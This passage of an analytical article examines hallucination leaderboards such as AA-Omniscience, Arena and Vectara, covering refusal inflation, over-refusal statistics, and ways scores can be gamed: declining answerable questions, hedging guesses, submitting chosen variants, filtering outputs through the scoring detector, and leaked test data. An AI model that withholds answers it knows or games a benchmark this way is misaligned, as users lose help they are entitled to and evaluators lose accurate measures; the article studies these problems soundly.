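| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22 | 33 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20 | 26 | 57 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If GPT-5.5 had matched Claude's hallucination rate at the same accuracy, its index score would have been about 3 points higher and its lead would have doubled, under the weights that VentureBeat had reported in January. Either OpenAI did not try to gain those points, or it could not gain them without giving up something it valued more.

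OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the 86% figure, but the press noticed it. The Decoder, a technology news site, called hallucinations the model's weak spot.

Laboratories' results also differed widely at the time, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure on all of them. The Artificial Analysis results page from that period lists hallucination rates of 17% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and 25% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Those rates alone are not enough to establish whether either company had trained for the ranking.

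OpenAI's rate had stayed high for several generations. GPT-5, which came out before AA-Omniscience existed, had a rate of 81%. GPT-5.4 reached 89%, according to Aigazine, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92%. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the rate had fallen to 51% with Astra, whose accuracy was four points higher than Sol's.

Four more correct answers per 100 questions cannot explain a fall of that size. Suppose Sol got 56 questions in 100 right and Astra 60, which is roughly what Astra's scores imply. Sol then gave about 40 wrong answers and Astra about 20. That leaves about 4 questions that Sol declined or got only partly right and about 20 for Astra, so Astra must have declined far more often.

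The fall of 41 percentage points in the hallucination rate added between 1.6 and 2.1 points to Astra's Intelligence Index score, based on the weights the index gave that rate in June and September. Astra scored 53, which was 6 points higher than Sol and tied with Claude Fable 5.1. With Sol's hallucination rate, Astra would have finished behind Claude Fable 5.1.

The sequence fits a delayed response to the ranking, since a laboratory needs months to train a new model, but it fits other explanations equally well. Artificial Analysis did not say why the rate fell, and OpenAI put little emphasis on the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, and none of them concerns factual errors.

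### The precedent of Arena

The best-documented cases of laboratories working to improve a rank come from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score R for each model, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the probability that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

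In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rank for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Arena voters had seen a different version from the one Meta released. *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) recounts that Meta's materials described the ranked version as an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". Researchers who compared the two found that the Arena version wrote longer, more polished answers with more emojis. Meta did not say that it had optimized the model for Arena, but a more conversational model is well suited to winning votes.

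Meta had also tested many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes how a company could enter several unreleased variants, see their scores, and publish only the best. Its most extreme case is Meta, with 27 private variants. The paper also names Google and OpenAI among the companies that Arena allowed to test many variants.

Picking the best of several scores inflates a rank even when the variants are equally good, because some happen to draw more favorable voters. If 27 identical models have independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A single entry's score has an expected error of zero. How much this distorted Arena's rankings is disputed, and Arena published a response to the paper.

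A company can benefit from luck even without private tests. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study what happens when a company openly enters several copies of the same model. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the company another chance to come first. Adding a copy also changes the competition that every other model faces, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. A copy therefore helps the company when the original has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning.

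Small differences between models make this easier. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena's top model beat the twentieth in only 58% of their contests, and a typical pair of models had tens to hundreds of votes comparing them. With 100 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points, more than half of the leader's 8-point margin above 50%. Singh and colleagues had entered identical copies of a model and seen one finish several places above another, though their published error margins overlapped.

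Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before the site publishes their scores. If the votes contradict the company's order, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters a model and a copy, and ranks the original first. If the copy gets the higher score by luck, both receive the original's lower score, so the company gains nothing from the copy.

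In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use Arena data to show that someone could also raise a model's rank by entering copies of unrelated models that it tends to beat. Their experiments reveal a weakness in this kind of ranking but do not show that any laboratory has exploited it.

Much of this does not apply to hallucination rankings. AA-Omniscience compares answers with a reference, so a charming style should not help, and a model's score does not depend on which other models enter. Luck also matters less, because on a test of 3,000 questions the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.9 points. Choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add less than 2 points, and probably much less because every variant answers the same questions.

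A laboratory could lower its hallucination rate by submitting a variant trained to decline more often, much as Meta raised its Arena rank with a chattier one. Artificial Analysis offers private testing and had access to GPT-5.5 before release, but there is no evidence that OpenAI used this to choose between variants. Even without a special variant, a result may describe a version of the model that few people use. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5.5 come from a research environment at the highest reasoning setting, and the company notes that ChatGPT's output may sometimes differ slightly.

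### A model of the competition

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses game theory to examine whether this kind of competition can reach a stable outcome. The paper concerns "benchmaxxing", or training that raises a benchmark score more than it improves the model.

The game has a test designer and several developers. Each developer has a model of underlying quality θ and chooses an amount of effort e to spend on training for the test. The designer sees only the resulting score, v(θ, e). The developer of the model ranked r receives a reward R_r, such as publicity or customers, and pays the cost of its effort, c(e). Its payoff is therefore

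R_r − c(e)

The competition is in a Nash equilibrium if no developer can raise its payoff by changing its own effort while the others keep theirs the same. Chen and colleagues prove that any equilibrium must rank the models by underlying quality, and they show that no developer trains for the test in such an equilibrium. The weakest model comes last anyway, so its developer has no reason to spend money on that training. The next weakest model beats it without any effort, so its developer spends nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each model up the ranking.

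But zero effort is stable only if no developer wants to overtake the model directly above. For every rank, the cost of overtaking must be at least as large as the extra reward:

c(effort needed to overtake) ≥ R_(r−1) − R_r

If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the second developer can take the lead at a cost of 2. It would gain 6, so it trains for the test. The first developer then trains to win its place back, which makes the second developer's spending worthless unless it trains further. Once further training costs more than 6, the second developer does better to stop. The first developer then no longer needs to spend either, and the cycle can begin again.

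The paper's abstract says that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, but the theorem applies only when the reward for overtaking a rival exceeds the effort required. This condition is easiest to meet when scores are close together, as they are on tests that are very easy or very hard for all the models. Nobody has measured these rewards for real laboratories. The theorem also assumes that each developer chooses a definite amount of effort rather than choosing at random.

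#### Tune-before-test

The proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, is for the designer to train every model on the same material from the benchmark before testing it. This works if training has diminishing returns, because a model that has already had a lot of training gains little from more, and overtaking a better model then takes a lot of effort. If every model gets enough of this training, the zero-effort equilibrium returns and the ranking follows underlying quality.

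Chen and colleagues illustrate this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model from Alibaba, on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to. They treat size as a stand-in for quality. Without tune-before-test, a developer needed only 18 additional training steps, or 144 examples, to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take an estimated 384,668 more. That estimate comes from extending fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the training the researchers carried out, so it is better evidence that changing the ranking becomes much harder than of exactly how much harder.

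#### Does the model fit hallucination tests?

The theory assumes that a better model scores higher after the same amount of training, and that catching up gets no easier for a weaker model as the target score rises. These assumptions are plausible for accuracy on recall questions, since a model that has stored few facts cannot easily learn thousands more. They fail for the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, where a weak model can get a perfect score by learning to decline every question. The theory also assumes that each model has a single underlying quality, but a hallucination test measures both how many facts a model has stored and how readily it guesses.

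Tune-before-test would also make the results less useful to buyers, who want to know whether a product guesses. If the publisher trained every model to decline when unsure, the results would no longer describe how the models behave when customers use them. The publisher would need either each model's weights or a way to train it through the laboratory's service, which is a serious obstacle for closed models. Open rubrics serve part of the same purpose with less work, since they require no retraining.

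Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tune-before-test costs money and blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly it adapts. They leave out random variation in scores and developers' uncertainty about their rivals.

Competition may be more stable if small improvements bring small rewards. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) assume that developers divide their investment among several skills and want to win as many comparisons as possible. Narrowly overtaking a rival then brings no sudden jump in reward, and an equilibrium exists if returns to investment diminish quickly enough. Developers can end up with different strengths if they can improve some skills with less investment than their competitors.

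Using data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Raman and colleagues found that developers improved more in categories where they trailed their rivals. OpenAI's progress on hallucination between Sol and Astra fits this pattern. But the pattern could arise without anyone training for a ranking, because a company that trails in some skill usually has more room to improve and can learn from others. Raman and colleagues do not assume that developers train for rankings.

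### Other reasons for fewer errors

Customers want models to make fewer false statements whether or not anyone ranks the models. OpenAI builds one of its tests from chats in which users complained of factual errors, and it promoted GPT-5.5 Instant with results on medicine, law and finance. On prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate of false claims fell from 1.5% with GPT-5.1 to 0.8% with GPT-5.2. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore reducing errors of the kind its users met while the ranking showed no similar improvement in its models' willingness to guess. This is the best evidence that something other than the ranking motivated the work, although the figures on ordinary prompts are OpenAI's own.

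Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect, especially in medicine, law and finance, where a false statement can be costly. Its effect is hard to separate from that of customer demand, because both give a company reason to reduce the same errors. OpenAI's published figures would look the same in either case.

Models also make fewer errors as they learn more. GPT-5.4 gave about 44 wrong answers per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, and GPT-5.5 gave 37. At GPT-5.4's hallucination rate of 89%, GPT-5.5's higher accuracy alone would have lowered the number to about 38, so nearly all the improvement came from answering more questions correctly.

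Most of the change from Sol to Astra was a new willingness to decline to answer, which greater knowledge cannot explain but better training methods might. In the Astra system card, OpenAI credits improvements in the model's alignment partly to changes in its pretraining data and in how it grades responses during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on its own output. A grader that penalized wrong guesses would produce the kind of change that Artificial Analysis measured, but OpenAI's summary does not connect the new grading to factual errors. Even if OpenAI used such a grader, its motive would be unclear, since a laboratory could adopt one to please customers, to climb the index, or both. Tests on recall questions that no ranking uses could help separate real improvement from tuning to the test, because tuning should produce a smaller gain on those questions.

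## Have models begun to decline too many questions?

Most models still guess much more often than they decline. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed AA-Omniscience results for more than 200 models and settings. Only eight declined more than half of the questions, even counting every partly correct answer as a decline. Google has since moved furthest toward declining. Its Gemini 4 Argon declines about twice as often as the model before it and gives fewer right answers.

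### What counts as refusal inflation

A model improves when it stops guessing at questions it would have got wrong. Refusal inflation occurs when a model's score rises because it declines more questions, including some it would have answered correctly.

Almost any cautious model withholds some right answers. The table shows what happens as a hypothetical model becomes more cautious. This model can estimate perfectly how likely each of its answers is to be right, and it is given 100 questions on which those chances run evenly from 0 to 100%.

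| Answers only when its chance of being right is above | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers withheld | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 21.9 | 3.1 | 75 | 28.1 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 90 | 40.5 | 0.82 |

The last column shows how many right answers the model loses for each wrong answer it avoids. A ratio of 0.33 is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a right answer does good. The 50% row is the best policy under the net score, yet the model still withholds a quarter of the right answers it could have given. Losing a few right answers therefore doesn't show that a model declines too much unless the ratio is also too high for the buyer's intended use.

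### Splitting a change in score

Two published figures, accuracy and the hallucination rate, are enough to separate the effect of more right answers from the effect of more declining. Let A be accuracy and H the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it, both written as fractions, with 0 for the older model and 1 for the newer. The net score is 100 × [A − H(1 − A)], and the change in it is exactly

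100 × [(1 + H₀)(A₁ − A₀) + (H₀ − H₁)(1 − A₁)]

The first term is the change that the new accuracy would have produced if the model had stayed as ready to guess as before. The second is the effect of the change in its readiness to guess.

The formula alone can't detect refusal inflation, because accuracy falls both when a model can answer fewer questions correctly and when it declines more questions it could have answered correctly. Researchers can distinguish the two by running the same model again with an instruction to make its best guess at every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. The additional correct answers are ones the model could have given the first time.

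### Google's models

The counts below are per 100 questions on the first version of AA-Omniscience. They are calculated from the published percentages, so some rows add up to 99 or 101.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56 | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

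Between the first two models, accuracy fell from 55.9% to 55.3% and the hallucination rate fell from 91% to 50%. On the full set of 6,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 39 fewer right answers and about 1,070 fewer wrong ones. By the formula, declining more often added 18 points to the net score and lower accuracy took away 1. The drop in accuracy may be chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro could have answered many more questions correctly than its predecessor but declined them, the change reflects better judgement about when to answer rather than refusal inflation.

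Argon is a harder case. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported an accuracy of 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a hallucination rate of 15%, the lowest of any leading model at the time. Declining more often raised the net score by about 17 points, and lower accuracy reduced it by about 8. If the two models know the same facts, about 15 of Argon's 20 additional declines per 100 questions replaced wrong answers and 5 replaced right ones. Argon therefore lost about 0.35 right answers for each wrong one it avoided, compared with 0.04 for the earlier change.

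That fits the definition of refusal inflation, because the score rose while the number of right answers fell. But the five-point drop could also be because Argon stores fewer facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five points may also be an underestimate. Argon is much more capable overall, and if it stores more facts than Gemini 3.1 Pro, then in every 100 questions it declines more than five that it could have answered correctly.

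A buyer could reasonably prefer either Argon or its rival GPT-6 Astra, whose net score of 43 was almost the same. Astra got 63 questions in 100 right and about 19 wrong. Argon got 13 fewer right and about 11 fewer wrong, which makes it a poor choice for brainstorming but a good one for drafting a legal filing.

Under the Intelligence Index weights of 10 and 5 that applied in September, Argon earned about 9.3 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience, slightly more than Astra's 8.8 or so, and both models scored 53 overall. Artificial Analysis said that lower hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent had driven Argon's gains. Lower hallucinations contributed little, since AA-Omniscience results account for only about 1.2 points of Argon's 23-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index.

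#### Gemini 4 Carbon and the current questions

Google announced a successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October. Artificial Analysis reports that Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Argon at its high setting both have a hallucination rate of about 4% on the current version of AA-Omniscience.

The published standings also limit how accurate the two Google models, Carbon and Argon, can be. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Google model can have scored above 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, a net score of 64 requires an accuracy of about 65%. Carbon and Argon therefore get at most about two-thirds of the questions right, give no more than 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, and decline or only partly answer at least about a third.

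Such a low error count suggests more caution than the net score rewards. Even if Argon's accuracy were only 40%, it would be wrong on about 6% of the questions it attempts. The imaginary model in the first table would reach that error rate only by withholding every answer with less than about an 88% chance of being right, whereas the net score favours answering whenever that chance is above 50%. Real questions may not be spread so evenly across levels of confidence, though. If a model is almost certain to be right on some questions and almost certain to be wrong on the rest, it can make few errors without withholding much.

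Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, although the model did not change between the two tests as far as is known. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but that should have had little effect on the rate, since the formula ignores questions a model gets right. Another difference between the versions of the test, such as the new automatic judge, probably contributed.

In *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, Franzen (2026) reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon, which seems to contradict the current page. The reasoning setting probably explains this. Franzen described Carbon's index score at high reasoning, while the entry that now leads the hallucination column used medium.

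Google's public account of Carbon concentrated on software engineering, security and the model's ability to work for days. Franzen noted that the company had not released a technical report at launch, so outsiders had little evidence for judging whether Google had trained its new models to decline questions. Artificial Analysis describes Argon as much more likely to acknowledge that it does not know an answer, but this does not establish why. Argon has been on general sale since October 13, so anyone with access could run the best-guess test on it.

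### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models don't show the same rise in declined questions, which suggests that rankings aren't pushing every laboratory towards models that decline more often. These counts are for the same version of the test, with each model at a high or maximum reasoning setting.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
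| GPT-5 | 41 | 49 | 11 | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38 | 32 | 30 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 45 | 11 | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 34 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 declined about 30 questions in 100, nearly three times as many as GPT-5. Its net score rose by 14 points, although it gave 3 fewer right answers. Its hallucination rate was 51%, while the other GPT-5 models had high rates. GPT-5.2 went back to guessing and lost about half of the gain in net score. A laboratory determined to climb this ranking would have had little reason to make that change.

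Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 almost entirely by declining more questions, while its accuracy stayed at about 46%. Opus 5 then answered far more questions. Under the formula, it gained about 20 points for higher accuracy and lost about 10 for a greater readiness to guess. In September, Jackson and colleagues listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, and it declined or only partly answered 9 questions in 100. Anthropic's flagship models have become less likely to decline as their accuracy has risen.

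NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that popular chatbots moved even more sharply away from declining questions. In August 2024, it prompted ten chatbots about false claims circulating in the news, and they gave no substantive response to 31% of the prompts. A year later, they responded to every prompt. Over the same year, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that rebutted it rose from 51% to 65%. False answers therefore rose by about 17 percentage points and useful ones by about 14, so the chatbots would have had a higher net score if they had kept declining as often as before.

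NewsGuard's test differs from AA-Omniscience in that its prompts concern recent news, some are meant to mislead the chatbot, and chatbots can now search the web for an answer. The results are more than a year old, but they show that models people use can stop declining questions even while public concern about hallucination is high.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Users can choose how long many models reason before answering, and this choice can affect how often a model declines as much as a new release does. The March figures from Jackson and colleagues include 11 models at more than one level of reasoning effort, excluding "minimal" settings, at which a model barely reasons. All 11 models, which come from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and others, had a higher hallucination rate at the higher setting.

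At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 got about 38 questions in 100 right and 38 wrong, and declined or partly answered 25. At its highest setting, it got 44 right and 45 wrong, and declined or partly answered 11. The longer reasoning turned about 13 declines into answers, but a little under half of those were right, so its net score barely changed.

The additional right answers don't prove that GPT-5.2 was declining questions it could have answered at medium effort, because longer reasoning can help a model work out or recall answers it couldn't reach before. They do show that a model may decline too many questions at one effort setting but not at another.

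Turning reasoning on can have the opposite effect from adding more of it. Claude Opus 4.6 declined more questions with reasoning at full effort than with none. Its hallucination rate fell from 76% to 61%, and its accuracy rose by about a point.

Comparisons between generations are less reliable than they look because a laboratory could improve its model's hallucination ranking by submitting it at a lower reasoning setting, without any new training. Carbon's leading entry uses medium reasoning, although Carbon also has a high setting.

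### Small models that rarely answer

Very small models, which can rank high by answering few questions, have the strangest results in the hallucination column. On the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B scored 1% in both August and September 2026. Jackson and colleagues listed G9v3-3B as the runner-up in August, at 12%. LFM3-1.7B is third on the current version, with 8%.

The headline results give accuracy only for the three most accurate models, so the accuracy of these two has to be estimated from other models of their size. In March, eight models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered between 3.6% (Gemma 3 1B) and 6.9% (Llama 3.2 1B) of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B is capable of about the same accuracy, it answers at most about 7 questions in 100 correctly, gets about 1 wrong and declines more than 90.

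A model that gave 5 right answers and 1 wrong one and declined the rest would be useless as a source of facts. Yet its net score would be about 4, close to the 4.8 that led the ranking at launch, though the best scores are now above 60.

Small size alone doesn't produce a low hallucination rate. In the March figures, Gemma 3 4B had the highest rate, 99%. It got about 8% of the questions right and guessed at nearly all the others. Two even smaller models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3.5 0.8B, each got about 1% right and had rates of 32% and 37%. They declined roughly two-thirds of the questions and got about a third wrong, which gave them net scores below −30. Whether a small model declines questions it can't answer evidently depends more on how its developer trains it than on its size.

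The March page's summary also listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus as the best models in this column, both at 0%, but neither appears in the data behind the charts. The zeros were almost certainly missing values, which would mean that a model can lead this column without having a score.

A small model that readily declines questions can still be useful alongside a search tool, but only if it answers when it knows the answer, which the hallucination rate doesn't measure.

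### What experiments show about the cost of caution

Comparing two generations of a model doesn't separate changes in caution from changes in knowledge. Experiments that make the same model more cautious avoid this problem, because the model must have withheld any right answers that disappear.

Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, both by using their method of answering each question twice and by telling GPT-5-mini to guess. The table uses their results to calculate how much is lost through caution and compares this with the changes between generations.

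| Comparison | Right answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Right answers lost per wrong answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same model, SimpleQA** | | | |
| GPT-5-mini, normal against forced guessing | 5.8 | 55.9 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5, answering twice | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, answering twice | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4, answering twice | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
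| Gemini 3 Pro, answering twice | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| **Different models, AA-Omniscience** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7 | 17.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 3.1 | 16.7 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 15 | 0.35 |

Having a model answer twice and decline when its answers differ is a crude method, because the first answer may still have been right. Gemini 3 Pro lost one right answer this way for roughly every two wrong ones it avoided. GPT-5-mini, which declined without such a rule, lost far fewer right answers for each wrong one it avoided. Training can therefore teach a model to decline better than a simple rule applied afterwards does, though GPT-5-mini is only one model and OpenAI has not published how it learned to decline.

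As a model becomes more cautious, the additional questions it declines also tend to include more that it would have answered correctly. It first declines the questions it knows least about, then more of those it half knows. Google's successive models fit this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro guessed at nearly everything, so its successor could decline many questions it had little chance of getting right and lose almost no correct answers. Argon had fewer such questions left to decline. If a model were more cautious than Argon, the additional questions it declined would probably include even more that it could have answered correctly.

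Another risk of training a model for one severe penalty, as *Honesty over Accuracy* did, is that the model may stay equally cautious when a user only wants a rough idea. A buyer would think the model declines too much, even if its behaviour suited the penalty it was trained on.

#### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, so a model that declines one always leaves something unsaid. Other tests include questions that a model ought to decline. AbstentionBench uses 20 datasets of questions, many of them impossible to answer or missing information that an answer would need. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench*, an entry in a database of AI tests, the benchmark scores a model with three measures:

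- Recall is the share of questions that should be declined that the model does decline.
- Precision is the share of the model's declines that were appropriate.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Refusal inflation shows up as high recall with low precision. A model that declines every question has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of questions that had no good answer. If that share is half, its F1 score is 0.67, which looks respectable even though the model answers nothing. If the share is a tenth, F1 falls to 0.18. The penalty for declining too much therefore depends on the mix of questions in the test.

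The database covers 23 models, whose average scores range from 0.49 to 0.81. Those averages combine the three measures, so a model with a middling score could be declining too rarely, too often, or on the wrong questions. Precision alone would be much more useful for judging refusal inflation.

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested 24 models with separate sets of questions for hallucination, safety, privacy and over-refusal. The over-refusal questions are harmless but are worded like dangerous requests. They found that safety and over-refusal were strongly linked. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

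A ranking that records only "not attempted" can't distinguish safety refusals from honest admissions of ignorance. AA-Omniscience, for example, has no separate category for a model that could give the lethal dose of a common drug but declines because of a safety rule. Tighter safety training could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate without making it any better at recognising which questions it can't answer correctly. The effect should be largest in medicine and computer security, and publishing abstentions by subject would help to reveal it.

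### Guards against silence, and what gets past them

Ranking publishers have three main ways to stop a model from ranking high just by declining questions. They can make accuracy part of the score, as the Intelligence Index does, publish the answer rate next to the hallucination rate, or exclude models that answer too rarely.

Vectara publishes the answer rate and applied its 95% cut-off in the launch chart of the 25 best models. The cut-off removes any model that refuses most of its work, but models near the top of the ranking can still lower their hallucination rates considerably by refusing some articles. The dataset has 7,731 articles, so a model could refuse 386 and still qualify. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which led with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, would have produced about 255 faulty summaries if it attempted every article. If it had refused exactly those articles, it would have scored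 0% with an answer rate of 96.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, with a rate of 13.6%, could at best have lowered its rate to about 9% by refusing 386 articles.

No model can identify its own faulty summaries perfectly, but a developer could come close on this test because Vectara sells the detector that does the scoring. Even though the articles are private, the developer could run each summary through the detector before replying and substitute the permitted refusal whenever the score fell below 0.5. There is no evidence that any laboratory has tried this. A customer might welcome such a filter, but the resulting score would measure the filter as much as the model. A stricter minimum answer rate of 99% would limit the gain to about one percentage point.

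A model can also lower its hallucination rate without lowering its answer rate by writing shorter summaries. Vectara's instructions set a maximum length but no minimum. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. About 9.6% of summaries with ten claims would then contain an error, but only 4.9% of summaries with five claims. The shorter summaries would leave out half the content, but the answer rate would be 100% in both cases. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so a careful reader can spot this, but the ranking doesn't adjust for length.

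#### Vague and hedged answers

Hedging is harder to guard against because it can be either a useful warning or a way to avoid responsibility. Under AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a response counts as an abstention if the model says it doesn't know and then names two possible people. If both names were wrong, the response would presumably still avoid the penalty, though a reader may well remember one of them. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by adding "I'm not certain, but it may be" to its guesses, as long as the judge counts them as abstentions.

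The Executive Brief's *Google paper tackles LLM hallucinations with “faithful uncertainty”* describes how some Google researchers want to define hallucinations as "confident errors", meaning wrong information given without a suitable warning. A hedged mistake would then count as a lesser failure, so a model could offer a doubtful answer as a possibility instead of guessing confidently or refusing. The article also says that businesses usually don't want to give up answers for reliability, so they favour models that respond to more questions. This commercial pressure works against refusal inflation and may help explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 answered more readily than the models before them.

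The proposal works only if the answers a model hedges are more likely to be wrong than the ones it states plainly. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It states 60 answers plainly, of which 57 are right, and hedges the other 40, of which 13 are right. A user who checks only the 40 hedged answers will miss 3 of the 30 errors. If the model hedged all 100 answers, the user would have to check nearly all of them to do as well. Yet a ranking that ignored hedged errors would give the model a perfect score for hedging everything.

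Publishers could catch this by reporting how often each model hedges, along with separate accuracy figures for plain and hedged answers. In the example, the first model would show 95% accuracy on plain answers and 33% on hedged ones, with 40% of its answers hedged. The second would show 70% accuracy, with all of its answers hedged.

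## Do test questions leak, and do scores hold on new ones?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It makes a score on a mathematics test misleading, because a model can repeat a memorised answer without being able to solve the problem. It also makes a score on a test of closed-book recall misleading, though less obviously. A model that has memorised a leaked answer does know that fact, but the publisher wants the score to indicate how many other facts the model knows, and a leaked answer gives no information about those.

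In the first version of AA-Omniscience, 600 of the 6,000 questions were public. The invented model from the first section got 50 questions in 100 right and 30 wrong, and declined 20. If its developer trained it on the answers to the public tenth, it would get 55 right and 27 wrong, and decline 18. Its net score would rise from 20 to 28, although it would be no more reliable outside the test. Its hallucination rate would stay at 60%, since 27 is 60% of the 45 questions it would get wrong or decline.

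Contamination is also harder to define for factual tests. Developers want their models to learn from Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and contains the answer to every question in FACTS Parametric. Finding an answer in the training data therefore doesn't by itself show contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies of test questions can leave behind paraphrases and discussions that point to the same answers. Ordinary encyclopedia articles also contain answers to factual test questions, but nobody would want developers to remove those articles.

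Tests of faithfulness are less vulnerable to leaks. A model trained on one of Vectara's articles still has to summarise it accurately, and there is no single correct summary to memorise.

### Ways to detect a leak

The most direct way to check for leaked questions is to search the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) did this for OLMo-2, a model with public training data, and estimated that 24% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, appeared there word for word. The figure for OLMo-1 was 1%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also did better on the questions found in OLMo-2's data than on the rest, by 14.2 percentage points in the humanities. Those questions may have leaked into Llama's training data too, or they may be easier.

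The leading laboratories don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of leaked questions in a model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four openly available base models, models that have had only pretraining. The researchers gave each one some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last.

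TriviaQA is, of the 20, the most similar to the recall questions in hallucination rankings, and no model reproduced more than 0.3% of it. This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers counted only exact copies, and a model may remember an answer without writing out the question unprompted. They also did not test SimpleQA or any of the rankings.

They also found signs of leaks in a finished product, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 computing tasks, its output included grading rules that were not in its instructions, compared with 1 for the earlier Kimi K3. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for a melody-harmonising task, its answer included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked.

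Factual questions have no hidden rules, but mistakes in the answer key could serve the same purpose. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions, or roughly 130, have a wrong or disputable reference answer. A model that often gives the key's wrong answers has probably learned from the key. A tester would have to leave out questions on which reputable sources disagree, because a model could have learned the key's answer from one of those sources.

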